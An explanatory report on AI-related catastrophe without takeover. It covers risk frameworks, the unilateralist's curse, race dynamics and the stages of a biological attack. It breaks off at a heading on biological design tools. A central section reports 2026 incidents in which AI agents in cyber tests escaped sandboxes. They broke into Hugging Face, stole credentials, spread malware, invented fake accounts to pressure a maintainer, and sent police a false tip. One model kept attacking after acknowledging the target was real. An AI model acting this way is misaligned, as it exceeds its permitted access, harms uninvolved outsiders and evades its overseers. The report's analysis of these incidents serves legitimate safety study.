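# AI disasters without an AI takeover: biological weapons, financial disruption and blinded satellites

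## What is an AI disaster without an AI takeover?

People can cause a disaster with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), through malice or carelessness, without any AI system gaining power over anyone. Such a disaster could involve biological weapons, financial disruption or blinded satellites. Debate about extreme AI risk has mostly concerned AI takeovers. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that talk of losing control to AI typically refers to a takeover by highly capable systems whose goals conflict with human ones.

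A biological disaster could begin with a small group that wants to start an epidemic but lacks the training. An AI system gives its members the guidance they would otherwise need from an experienced colleague, and they succeed instead of giving up. The disease spreads to other countries before health authorities realise that someone released it on purpose.

In finance, a disaster might start at a software supplier that serves hundreds of banks. Attackers could use AI to find a flaw in the supplier's code, or the supplier could rush out a faulty update that an AI system wrote. Many banks would then stop processing payments on the same morning. Customers locked out of their accounts at one bank would hurry to withdraw their money from others, until sound banks ran short of cash.

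In the satellite case, two nuclear powers are in a crisis. One side uses AI to break into a network that supports its enemy's conventional forces, and the intrusion also cuts off a satellite that the enemy relies on to detect missile launches. The enemy's leaders cannot tell whether this is a malfunction, a limited attack or the start of a nuclear strike, and they act as if it is a nuclear strike.

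### Takeover and the other risks

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control that people cannot reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a similar endpoint, permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of getting it back. In the paper's account, this could happen while people survive and even prosper. An irreversible transfer of authority to AI systems would therefore be a takeover even if nobody died. But a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions is not a takeover if people still govern what remains.

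"Loss of control" is a looser term. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that AI disruption can cause people to lose control even if no AI gains it. For example, a country whose payment system has stopped has lost some control in this sense.

For risks other than takeover, many analysts use a three-way division that Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, set out:

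- **Misuse** means that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm. Someone who fakes a video of a politician to disrupt an election is misusing AI.
- **An accident** happens when an AI system behaves in a way that nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.
- **Structural risk** arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, so that harm can follow even if nobody misuses the technology and nothing malfunctions. If AI helped one state to track another's missile submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis.

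Zwetsloot and Dafoe added the structural category because the other two focus on the last step before the harm. They compare AI to the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables required quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising armies. The railways could contribute to war without anyone misusing them, though historians still argue over how much they contributed to the First World War.

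The categories overlap in practice. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off that braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The death was an accident in that nobody wanted it, but it also had a structural cause and involved people who knew they were giving up some safety.

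### Actors and tools

Cases like Uber's call for a distinction between the people involved as well as between the events. A malicious actor is a person, group or state that intends the harm. A careless actor does not intend it but accepts more risk than the people exposed to it would. Someone who takes reasonable precautions but is unlucky is neither. Applying the test for carelessness takes some judgement, because the people at risk are not asked beforehand, but it covers conduct that the older terms "accident" and "misuse" handle badly. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter placed negligent but unintended events somewhere between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, replied that "accident" need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

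Both kinds of actor can use the same tools. A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions, writes code and can operate other software. An AI agent uses software or other tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Many agents are language models with access to a computer and permission to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents' independence makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm.

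Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. Companies and researchers benefit considerably from this, especially those with little money. But the developer cannot monitor how people use the model or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than with the other tools available, such as an internet search. Suppose 20 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 30 of another 100 complete it with the internet and a language model. The uplift is ten percentage points. Ordinary troubleshooting advice may therefore give much more uplift than a dangerous-sounding answer that any library could supply.

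### An agent that breaks in to finish a job

AI agents make it harder to draw the boundary with takeover. Suppose a company asks an agent for a piece of analysis. The agent needs data on another firm's server, so it breaks in and brings the server down in the process. Nobody at the company wanted a break-in, but it is unclear whether the company has lost control of its AI. Agents have already done comparable things on a small scale.

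Official definitions give different answers, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, show. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the break-in arguably qualifies. The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and a company that can simply switch the agent off has such a path. Stix and colleagues propose degrees instead. They grade events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm):

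- *Deviation* is harm that people can contain fairly easily. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure adapted from a threshold that the US government used for national-level events.
- *Bounded loss of control* does great damage, and people can stop it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

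The imagined break-in is a deviation. If the server had supported hospitals across a country, it might have become a bounded loss of control.

It would still not be a takeover. The agent had access to a machine only for the length of a task, and once someone shuts it down, people run both firms as before. Some of the damage may be permanent, since patients can die when a hospital's systems fail, but the agent's control is temporary. The agent was also still trying to carry out its instructions. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, calls this pattern "bounded misalignment" in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). A model with bounded misalignment may do the assigned task in a way its user would never have approved, but it does not pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. People are responsible for the break-in, and if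 they gave the agent wide access and little supervision, they were careless actors.

The incident would count as a takeover if the agent copied itself onto machines from which nobody could remove it and kept control of them permanently. It may also be a warning of takeover, since an agent willing to override a limit for the sake of a task shows the tendency that worries people who expect one. But an event can be a warning of takeover and still do its damage without one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes power-seeking systems from those that are merely unpredictable.

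The outcome of a disaster also does not show whether an AI took over. Stix and colleagues found only twelve loss-of-control scenarios in the literature that were concrete enough to estimate the harm. Four ended in human extinction. The rest included engineered pandemics, economic disruption and a large war, all of which people could also cause using AI as a tool.

Barak's essay, published in July 2026, places these disasters in a wider list. It asks what could have happened if the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly by some point in the 2030s, and it sorts the answers into overlapping families:

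- catastrophic misuse, through cyberattacks or through biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- misaligned AI that disempowers people or harms them on a mass scale;
- concentration of power in a few human hands;
- a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian states;
- a "hot mess", in which many lesser troubles combine and no single cause explains the result.

The biological pathway and a deliberate attack on banks are both catastrophic misuse. A financial failure caused by carelessness or a satellite crisis fits better under the hot mess, which Barak guesses is the likeliest form of a bad outcome. Barak sketches one such outcome, making plain that it is speculation. Job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack with AI help prompts the US government to restrict new models, and the United States and China race in secret until one of them is tempted to strike while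 it is ahead. Misaligned AI plays a part, because one or two secret models act in the outside world without authorization and feed rumours of their growing power, but governments make the decisions about restricting models, racing and whether to strike.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

A list of bad outcomes does not show where anyone could intervene. For that, national security analysts often break a risk into parts, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think tank's report from May of that year, applies their usual formula to AI:

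Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors who could do harm, their intent and their capability. Vulnerability is any weakness that lets the threat cause harm. Consequence is the harm that follows, including harm from people's reactions. Polio shows why the parts are worth separating. Vaccination sharply reduced people's vulnerability, so the risk fell even though the virus survived. During the Cold War, hotlines between governments made misunderstandings less likely, and arms treaties were meant to limit how much a war could destroy.

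AI can affect every term. It can make an attacker more capable, add software that nobody fully understands to systems people depend on, and speed events up until people have little time to check what is happening.

In the biological pathway, the threat is a group that wants to cause mass death and gains skill from AI. The vulnerability is weak checks on dangerous materials and slow detection of outbreaks, and the consequence depends on how far the disease spreads before treatment and other measures bring it under control. In finance, the threat is an attacker or a reckless firm, the vulnerability is that many firms rely on the same few suppliers, and the consequence ranges from a day of failed payments to a general crisis. For satellites, the threat is anyone able to interfere with them, the vulnerability is a government's dependence on a few spacecraft and the short time it has to decide,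 and the consequence could extend to nuclear war.

The Federation of American Scientists calls the formula a heuristic because its terms affect one another. For example, if banks strengthen their own defences, attackers may turn to the banks' suppliers. Halving one term therefore does not necessarily halve the risk, even though the formula multiplies the terms. The formula also fits careless actors poorly, because they have no harmful intent to count. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) avoids the phrase "threat modeling" for much the same reason, since some AI risks have no clear threat actor. For careless actors, the threat is best read as the capability they release and the risk they are willing to take with it.

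### How bad is a catastrophe?

Writers on AI use "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets a low threshold. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises its definition of a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Chin's threshold is closer to several million deaths or a severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve the word for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people, but still allow recovery. Surveys of experts use other thresholds.

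Which disasters count depends on the test used. A single airliner crash could pass California's test if an AI model had contributed to it, but it could not pass any of the others. A week without card payments might cost shops billions in lost sales without destroying any property, so it is unclear whether California's test would include it. A satellite crisis that leaders defuse at the last moment might kill nobody but still change alliances and restart an arms race, and only a political test would count it.

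The probability of an AI disaster also depends on how severe an event must be to count as one. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe with 50 deaths and another who gives a 1% chance of one with several million may not disagree. Forecasters also have more past evidence about smaller events.

### Kinds of evidence

That record of past events is one source of evidence. It gives base rates, or how often each kind of event has happened, but most of it predates capable AI. Controlled trials can measure uplift directly by giving some participants an AI system and others only the internet, though for safety the tasks must be harmless stand-ins. Incident reports come from real use but include only the failures that someone noticed and disclosed. Simulations, such as market models and war games, let researchers study events that nobody could stage, but the results depend on the assumptions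 built into them. Forecasts gather the judgement of experts and practised forecasters, but for very rare events it is hard to tell afterwards who judged well.

The balance among these sources differs from risk to risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on model tests, incident statistics and expert assessments, makes the same point. Bengio and colleagues report solid empirical evidence for some present harms, while the case for dangers from future systems rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world. They say governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma", because early action may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

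Biology is the pathway best suited to controlled trials, because researchers can compare how beginners do at safe laboratory work with and without AI. Finance has a long history of runs and outages, but nearly all of them happened before banks used language models. Nobody can run a trial of a nuclear crisis, so to study blinded satellites, researchers rely more on war games and on how leaders behaved in earlier alarms.

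## How can people who intend no harm cause a disaster?

Some dangerous steps need only one person's decision. If ten laboratories hold the same hazardous research result and nine keep it private, the tenth can still publish it, and nobody can then withdraw it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines such cases when everyone involved means well.

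### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but some overrate the step's value and others underrate it. One overestimate is enough for the step to go ahead, so the member who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone, and the group takes harmful steps more often than it should. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

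Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar effect in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Schubert (2022) gives examples of the unilateralist's curse, including a leak of information about weapons technology, a single country's decision to cool the climate by geoengineering, and the introduction of rabbits to Australia.

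To see how strong the effect can be, suppose several companies each have an AI model that would speed up vaccine research but could also help someone make a biological weapon. Each company is deciding whether to release its model for anyone to download. A release would do more harm than good, and its true value to society is −1 in arbitrary units. Each company's estimate of that value is off by a random error, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A company releases its model if its estimate is above 0.

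One company makes this mistake only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 0.16. It holds back with a probability of about 0.84. For *n* companies, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − 0.84ⁿ

That gives 16% for one company, 58% for five and 82% for ten. The probability rises because more companies could make a large error, even though each is as careful and competent as a company acting alone.

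The calculation assumes that the companies' errors are independent. If every company relied on the same flawed risk assessment, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance would stay at 16% however many there were. If half of the variance in their errors came from a shared source, the chance with five companies would be about 41%.

It also assumes that the companies do not consult one another. If five of them acted on the average of their estimates, a harmful release would go ahead only about 1% of the time, because their errors would tend to cancel out. Even without consulting its rivals, a company has some evidence against releasing a model if nine competent rivals could have released a similar one and none did.

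Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy. Someone in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own estimate suggests, by enough to improve results across similar situations. They could talk to the others first, follow a group decision, defer to the prevailing view or require a wider margin of safety. With five companies, each would need to act only if its estimate were above about 0.8, instead of above 0, to bring the risk back down to the 16% of a single company.

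The objection is that deference also blocks good actions. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay posted online in reply to the paper, defends people who act without wider consent. The same example can be used to test this. Suppose that a release would be beneficial, with a true value of +1, and compare four ways in which the five companies might decide:

| Rule for going ahead | Chance of a harmful release (−1) | Chance of a beneficial release (+1) |
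|---|---|---|
| Any one company can act alone | 58% | over 99.9% |
| At least three of the five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| The average estimate must be above 0 | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | under 0.1% | 42% |

A veto for every company would stop more than half of the beneficial releases. The example therefore supports consultation much more than a veto. But it also makes consultation look better than it is, because it assumes that everyone wants the common good. An employee who discovers that their company is hiding a danger would be wrong to defer to colleagues who profit from hiding it. Deference makes most sense when a step is irreversible, the possible harm is far larger than the benefit, and the other members of the group have no personal stake in the decision.

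The curse requires many actors, but one person's misjudgement can also cause a disaster. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. Morris later said the aim was to find out how large the network was. The program destroyed no files, but it kept copying itself onto machines that already had it, far faster than Morris had expected, until they were too slow to use. It reached an estimated 6,000 computers, or roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. A friend of Morris's sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the program, but the network was so disrupted that the message arrived too late to help.

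### When other people bear the cost

Morris misjudged what the program would do. Other people understand a danger well enough but accept it because most of the harm would fall on someone else.

Suppose a company can make an extra $20 million by skipping a safety review. Skipping it adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost other people $10 billion, so the expected harm is $100 million. But if the whole company is worth $500 million, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 million. On average, skipping the review leaves the company $15 million better off and society as a whole $80 million worse off. Better information would not change the company's decision. A right to sue afterwards would not change it either, because a bankrupt company could not pay for most of the damage. Compulsory insurance or a rule that applies before the accident might change the decision.

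The NotPetya attack of June 2017 shows how an attacker can be malicious towards one group and careless towards another. The United States and Britain attributed it to Russia's military, which was targeting Ukraine. The attackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software then spread by itself through the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to rebuild thousands of servers and tens of thousands of computers, the drug maker Merck lost production, and the software also reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Russia had little reason to shut down Maersk, and it paid for almost none of the damage outside Ukraine.

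People exposed to a biological risk may not know it exists. In April 1979 a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died, most of whom had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind, and farm animals died in villages up to 50 kilometres away. According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody recorded this in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without the filter. The missing log entry was an ordinary mistake, but the decision to make anthrax in secret beside a city of more than a million people was far more careless, because residents had no chance to object or prepare. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

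The 1977 influenza pandemic may be a far deadlier case, but its origin is still in dispute. A strain of H1N1 influenza that had disappeared in the 1950s returned in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It was genetically very close to strains from about 1950. If it had been circulating since then, it should have accumulated many more mutations, which suggests that it had been stored frozen. Some researchers suspect a laboratory accident, and others a vaccine trial using live virus that had not been weakened enough. Chinese and Soviet scientists denied that their laboratories were responsible, and no conclusive evidence has emerged. The illness was fairly mild and mainly affected people too young to have been exposed to the earlier strain, but one common estimate is that it killed about 700,000 people. If research or a vaccine trial did cause the pandemic, the people responsible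 intended no harm and may have been trying to prevent disease.

### Fear of losing a race

A company may also judge a danger correctly, expect to suffer from it, and go ahead because it thinks that a rival will.

Suppose two companies are about to release powerful AI models, and each needs three more months to test its model properly. If both wait, neither falls behind and the public is safer. But if one expects the other to release immediately, it expects to lose customers and investors by waiting, while the public still faces the risk from the rival's model. Both companies may then release early, although each would prefer that they both wait. This can happen even when neither is in a hurry, if each believes the other is. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of the Uber car, whose engineers had switched off its emergency braking, involved similar pressure.

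Race pressure can also distort judgement. People who badly want to release a product have a motive to believe the more reassuring test results, which produces the overestimates that the unilateralist's curse depends on. If all the companies in a race share this motive, their errors will be correlated and biased in the same direction, so averaging their opinions would remove much less of the error than in the worked example.

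Governments face similar incentives. SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that President Trump said the United States should be careful about restricting AI companies, to avoid a result in which "all of the sudden we come in second to China." A national rule would stop American companies from undercutting one another's safety work, but it would not bind Chinese companies. An agreement between the two governments could bind both countries' companies if each government could check whether the other was complying.

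There is some evidence that companies can slow down together. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed some models, released others to selected partners first and paused some training. AI companies have also signed a joint letter, Pacing the Frontier. But Axios notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the two have slowed down as much as they would without competitors.

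### AI agents on other people's systems

The pauses followed a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted on outsiders' computers. Nobody had asked the agents to attack real organisations. Most of the incidents happened while staff were testing how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks, to judge the danger before a release.

In July an agent running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent compromised some of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and OpenAI disclosed the breach the following week, according to *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026), a Reuters story in The Korea Times. An OpenAI agent had also hijacked a German wiki forum, and Collins (2026) reports in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that OpenAI kept quiet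 about it for weeks.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests and searched its records. The next day it found three incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed since April, about three months. Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests, had misunderstood each other about internet access (Virtualization Review, 2026). The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models were connected and treated real systems as part of the exercise. One model stole login credentials, and another uploaded malicious software that 15 systems downloaded, according to Open's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET*.

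Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's first search missed an incident. Anthropic had checked about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models had done) in which it thought a model could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. In August it discovered that it had left some transcripts out, and that these included a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as those four.

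The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed its incident much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

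In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer, who refused to accept the code. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting harm in the outside world.

Other incidents did not involve hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that should have required payment or permission, and got around limits on their own web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

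One of them still caused a public row. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was trying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip from a supposed witness on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out purchases, new accounts and anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July and that Anthropic did not find it in its logs until 28 September. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Their website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it.

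The organisations have since tightened their controls. Anthropic built a monitor that watches for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the monitor blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October investigation, the company also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm its monitoring worked. It is also changing how it trains its models. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding live monitoring and extra checks that a task can be solved in the intended way.

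### Who was careless?

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejects the word "rogue", which many headlines used to describe OpenAI's agent. The agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", Woodward says in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, and it did so by cheating. A critic quoted by SAN accuses OpenAI of blaming the model for a badly run experiment.

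Both are largely right about responsibility. People chose the task, the model and the environment. In many of these tests they had also deliberately removed the public version's safeguards, because testing with them on could miss what a model can do. But Hugging Face and the software maintainer had not agreed to take part, and the testers' employers would have suffered only part of the harm if the experiment had gone badly.

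AISI had allowed internet access when models were weaker, and it says it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as they improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a configuration error made the challenge appear to the agent to have no solution within the rules. That may have encouraged the agent to break them, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

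Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents are harder to classify. Its staff thought the models had no internet connection, and a company that takes reasonable precautions and is let down by a contractor may just be unlucky. But the misunderstanding lasted for months and nobody checked the connection, although checking would have been a small burden compared with the possible damage. By that standard Anthropic was careless, though less clearly than if it had knowingly connected the models to the internet.

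Better-configured tests would not remove the whole problem, because the models' behaviour matters too. Anthropic reports that it edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, then ran Mythos 5 from the edited record. The model still attacked, even though it acknowledged that real harm had become more likely. A human tester who realised that the target was a real company would normally stop, and an organisation that relies on its agents to do the same is exposing strangers to risk.

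### From small harms to large ones

None of the 2026 incidents came close to a disaster, but they show that capable agents sometimes act against outsiders while pursuing an ordinary task, even at organisations that take safety seriously. They also show the importance of fast detection. AISI contained its incident within an hour of the alert, but its agents had been active for up to three days by then, and Anthropic took months to find some of its cases. A faster or more damaging agent could have done a great deal of harm in that time.

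The incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often agents misbehave. Agents misbehaved in about 8% of AISI's runs, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The conditions were also unusual. Anthropic thinks such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to hack anything, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. But the known cases come from organisations that searched their records and published what they found, and others may not have looked.

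The absence of serious harm is also weak evidence of safety. If 19 independent actions had all been harmless, the chance of harm from each could still be as high as about 15%, at the usual 95% confidence level. AISI's 19 actions were closely connected, so they are even weaker evidence. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance kept the agent from succeeding, and that no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable one.

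The older cases suggest that the size of a disaster depends less on how careless people were than on what they released. The lapse at Sverdlovsk was serious, but anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the outbreak was limited to the people and animals exposed to the plume. If the 1977 influenza began with a laboratory or vaccine error, that error may have been no worse than the one at Sverdlovsk, but the virus could spread between people and killed roughly 10,000 times as many. Morris's program and NotPetya also did most of their damage by copying themselves. In the 2026 incidents, shutting down the agents ended most of the activity, although others could still find some of what the agents had left online.

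Small harms can also make large ones less likely, if people learn from them. Within weeks of the Morris worm, the US Defense Department's research agency funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to attacks on the internet. But for more than a decade, the Soviet Union's story about contaminated meat kept other laboratories from learning what had gone wrong.

AI companies have so far been closer to the first example than the second, though the weeks of silence over the German forum are a reason for doubt. Concern should fall if independently monitored agents with open internet access complete many varied tasks without such incidents. It should rise sharply if an agent in ordinary use, with its safeguards on, causes damage that keeps spreading after its operators shut it down.

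## What would a biological attacker need, and where could AI help?

Someone who wants to kill many people with a biological weapon must choose an agent (a germ, or a poison that a living thing produces), obtain it, produce enough of it, release it so that it reaches people, and keep the effort secret. AI is likely to help much more with some of these tasks than with others.

| Stage | Main obstacle | How much AI might help |
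|---|---|---|
| Choosing an agent | Knowledge | A good deal, because the work is mostly reading and judgement |
| Obtaining it | Material | Little, because laws, locks and suppliers' checks control access |
| Producing it | Hands-on skill | Somewhat, mainly by explaining why an attempt failed |
| Releasing it | Hands-on skill | Somewhat, though few people have experience and rehearsal is risky |
| Avoiding detection | Secrecy | Unclear, because AI can replace accomplices but may also leave records |

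Production is hard largely because it requires tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. A beginner can follow a bread recipe exactly and still ruin the loaf, because a recipe cannot fully describe how the dough should feel. Laboratory work has many steps like this, and scientists usually learn them from colleagues over months or years.

A language model cannot do laboratory work for a beginner, but unlike a textbook it can answer questions about what went wrong. Experts disagree about how much difference this makes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill is still a significant barrier for non-experts, though it also cites an analysis that considers the barrier overstated. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program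 for Biodefense* (2026) argues that language models can already give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. Researchers have begun to test such claims in controlled trials.

Secrecy makes the other stages harder. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* points out that governments, research institutions and drug companies have more money and better facilities than attackers, who must work covertly. An attacker cannot openly hire an expert or show a failed experiment to a colleague. An AI adviser could partly replace these people, leaving fewer accomplices who might go to the police. But a company that runs an AI model can keep records of conversations, so asking for help could also expose the attacker.

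### How the obstacles multiply

An invented example shows why having several stages matters. Give each of the five stages a 50% chance of success, and assume that failure at any one of them ends the attempt. The chance of getting through all five is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

If AI raises one stage from 50% to 90%, the overall chance of success rises to about 6%. If it raises two stages to 90%, the overall chance is about 10%. Even perfect help with a single stage could only double the original figure, because the other four would be as hard as before.

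Help is most valuable to an attacker at the hardest stage. If one stage has a 5% chance of success and the other four have 80% each, the overall chance of success is about 2%. Making one of the easier stages certain would raise that only to 2.6%, but raising the hardest stage to 40% would raise it to 16%. An AI system that is excellent at choosing an agent may therefore add little risk if the attacker's main difficulty is production.

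Multiplying the chances of success at each stage can also make an attack look harder than it is, because attackers can sometimes try again. With three tries at each stage, a 50% chance of passing that stage rises to 87.5%, and the chance of completing all five stages rises from 3% to 51%. Each failure takes time and money and may attract attention, so few attackers could retry everything, but advice that made retries quicker would be valuable to them.

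The other reason is that people who are good at one stage are often good at the rest. If half of all groups had a 90% chance of completing each stage and the other half had a 10% chance, the average chance at each stage would be 50%. But nearly 30% of the groups would succeed overall, almost all from the skilled half. An analyst who multiplied the averages would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost ten. For the same reason, AI that made a group competent at every stage would be far more worrying than AI that excelled at one.

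### A cult, an insider and a state

History fits the idea that different attackers face different obstacles. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had thousands of members, some with scientific training, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo but killed nobody, partly because its anthrax came from a strain that vets use to vaccinate animals. The cult later turned to sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and killed more than 20 people in two attacks, the second on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

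Aum had money, laboratories and several years, so its main problem was a lack of skill and judgement. A knowledgeable adviser might have noticed some of its mistakes. Groups like Aum are therefore the clearest reason to worry about AI advice, although no one can say whether better advice would have been enough.

The 2001 anthrax letters required far fewer resources. Someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the material, the training and a legitimate reason to work with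 anthrax, so AI would have added little.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, but it kept a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. From the 1970s, a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran a large part of the programme, alongside military sites such as the one at Sverdlovsk. Biopreparat had the resources of a state, so it could train its own specialists and spend years working through failures. Western governments did not understand how large the programme was until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

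CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that terrorists and apocalyptic groups have often attempted biological attacks, but with limited success because the weapons are hard to make and use. States have the means, but CNAS considers them unlikely to launch large biological attacks soon because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise.

A successful attack can also stay small. The anthrax letters, like the Sverdlovsk leak, harmed only people exposed to the spores. A contagious disease could do far more damage, but it could also kill the attackers' own supporters or fellow citizens. That risk may deter a government more than a cult that wants the world to end.

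### Helping novices and helping experts

AI could increase the danger in two ways. It could help novices do what experts already can, which biosecurity researchers call raising the floor. It could also help experts do what nobody yet can, which they call raising the ceiling. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that researchers at first expected language models to raise the floor and specialised biological models to raise the ceiling.

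Raising the floor mainly increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, and raising the ceiling mainly increases how much damage one attack could do. Chan and colleagues expect AI to help some attackers more than others. A lone beginner gains information but still lacks equipment and practice. An organised group can divide the work and act on the same information. States gain the least in relative terms because they already have experts, but even a small improvement could matter greatly to a programme with its own laboratories and secret data.

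People with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Far more people have some training than have experience with dangerous pathogens. A study of complete beginners could therefore miss the people AI helps most.

### Biological design tools

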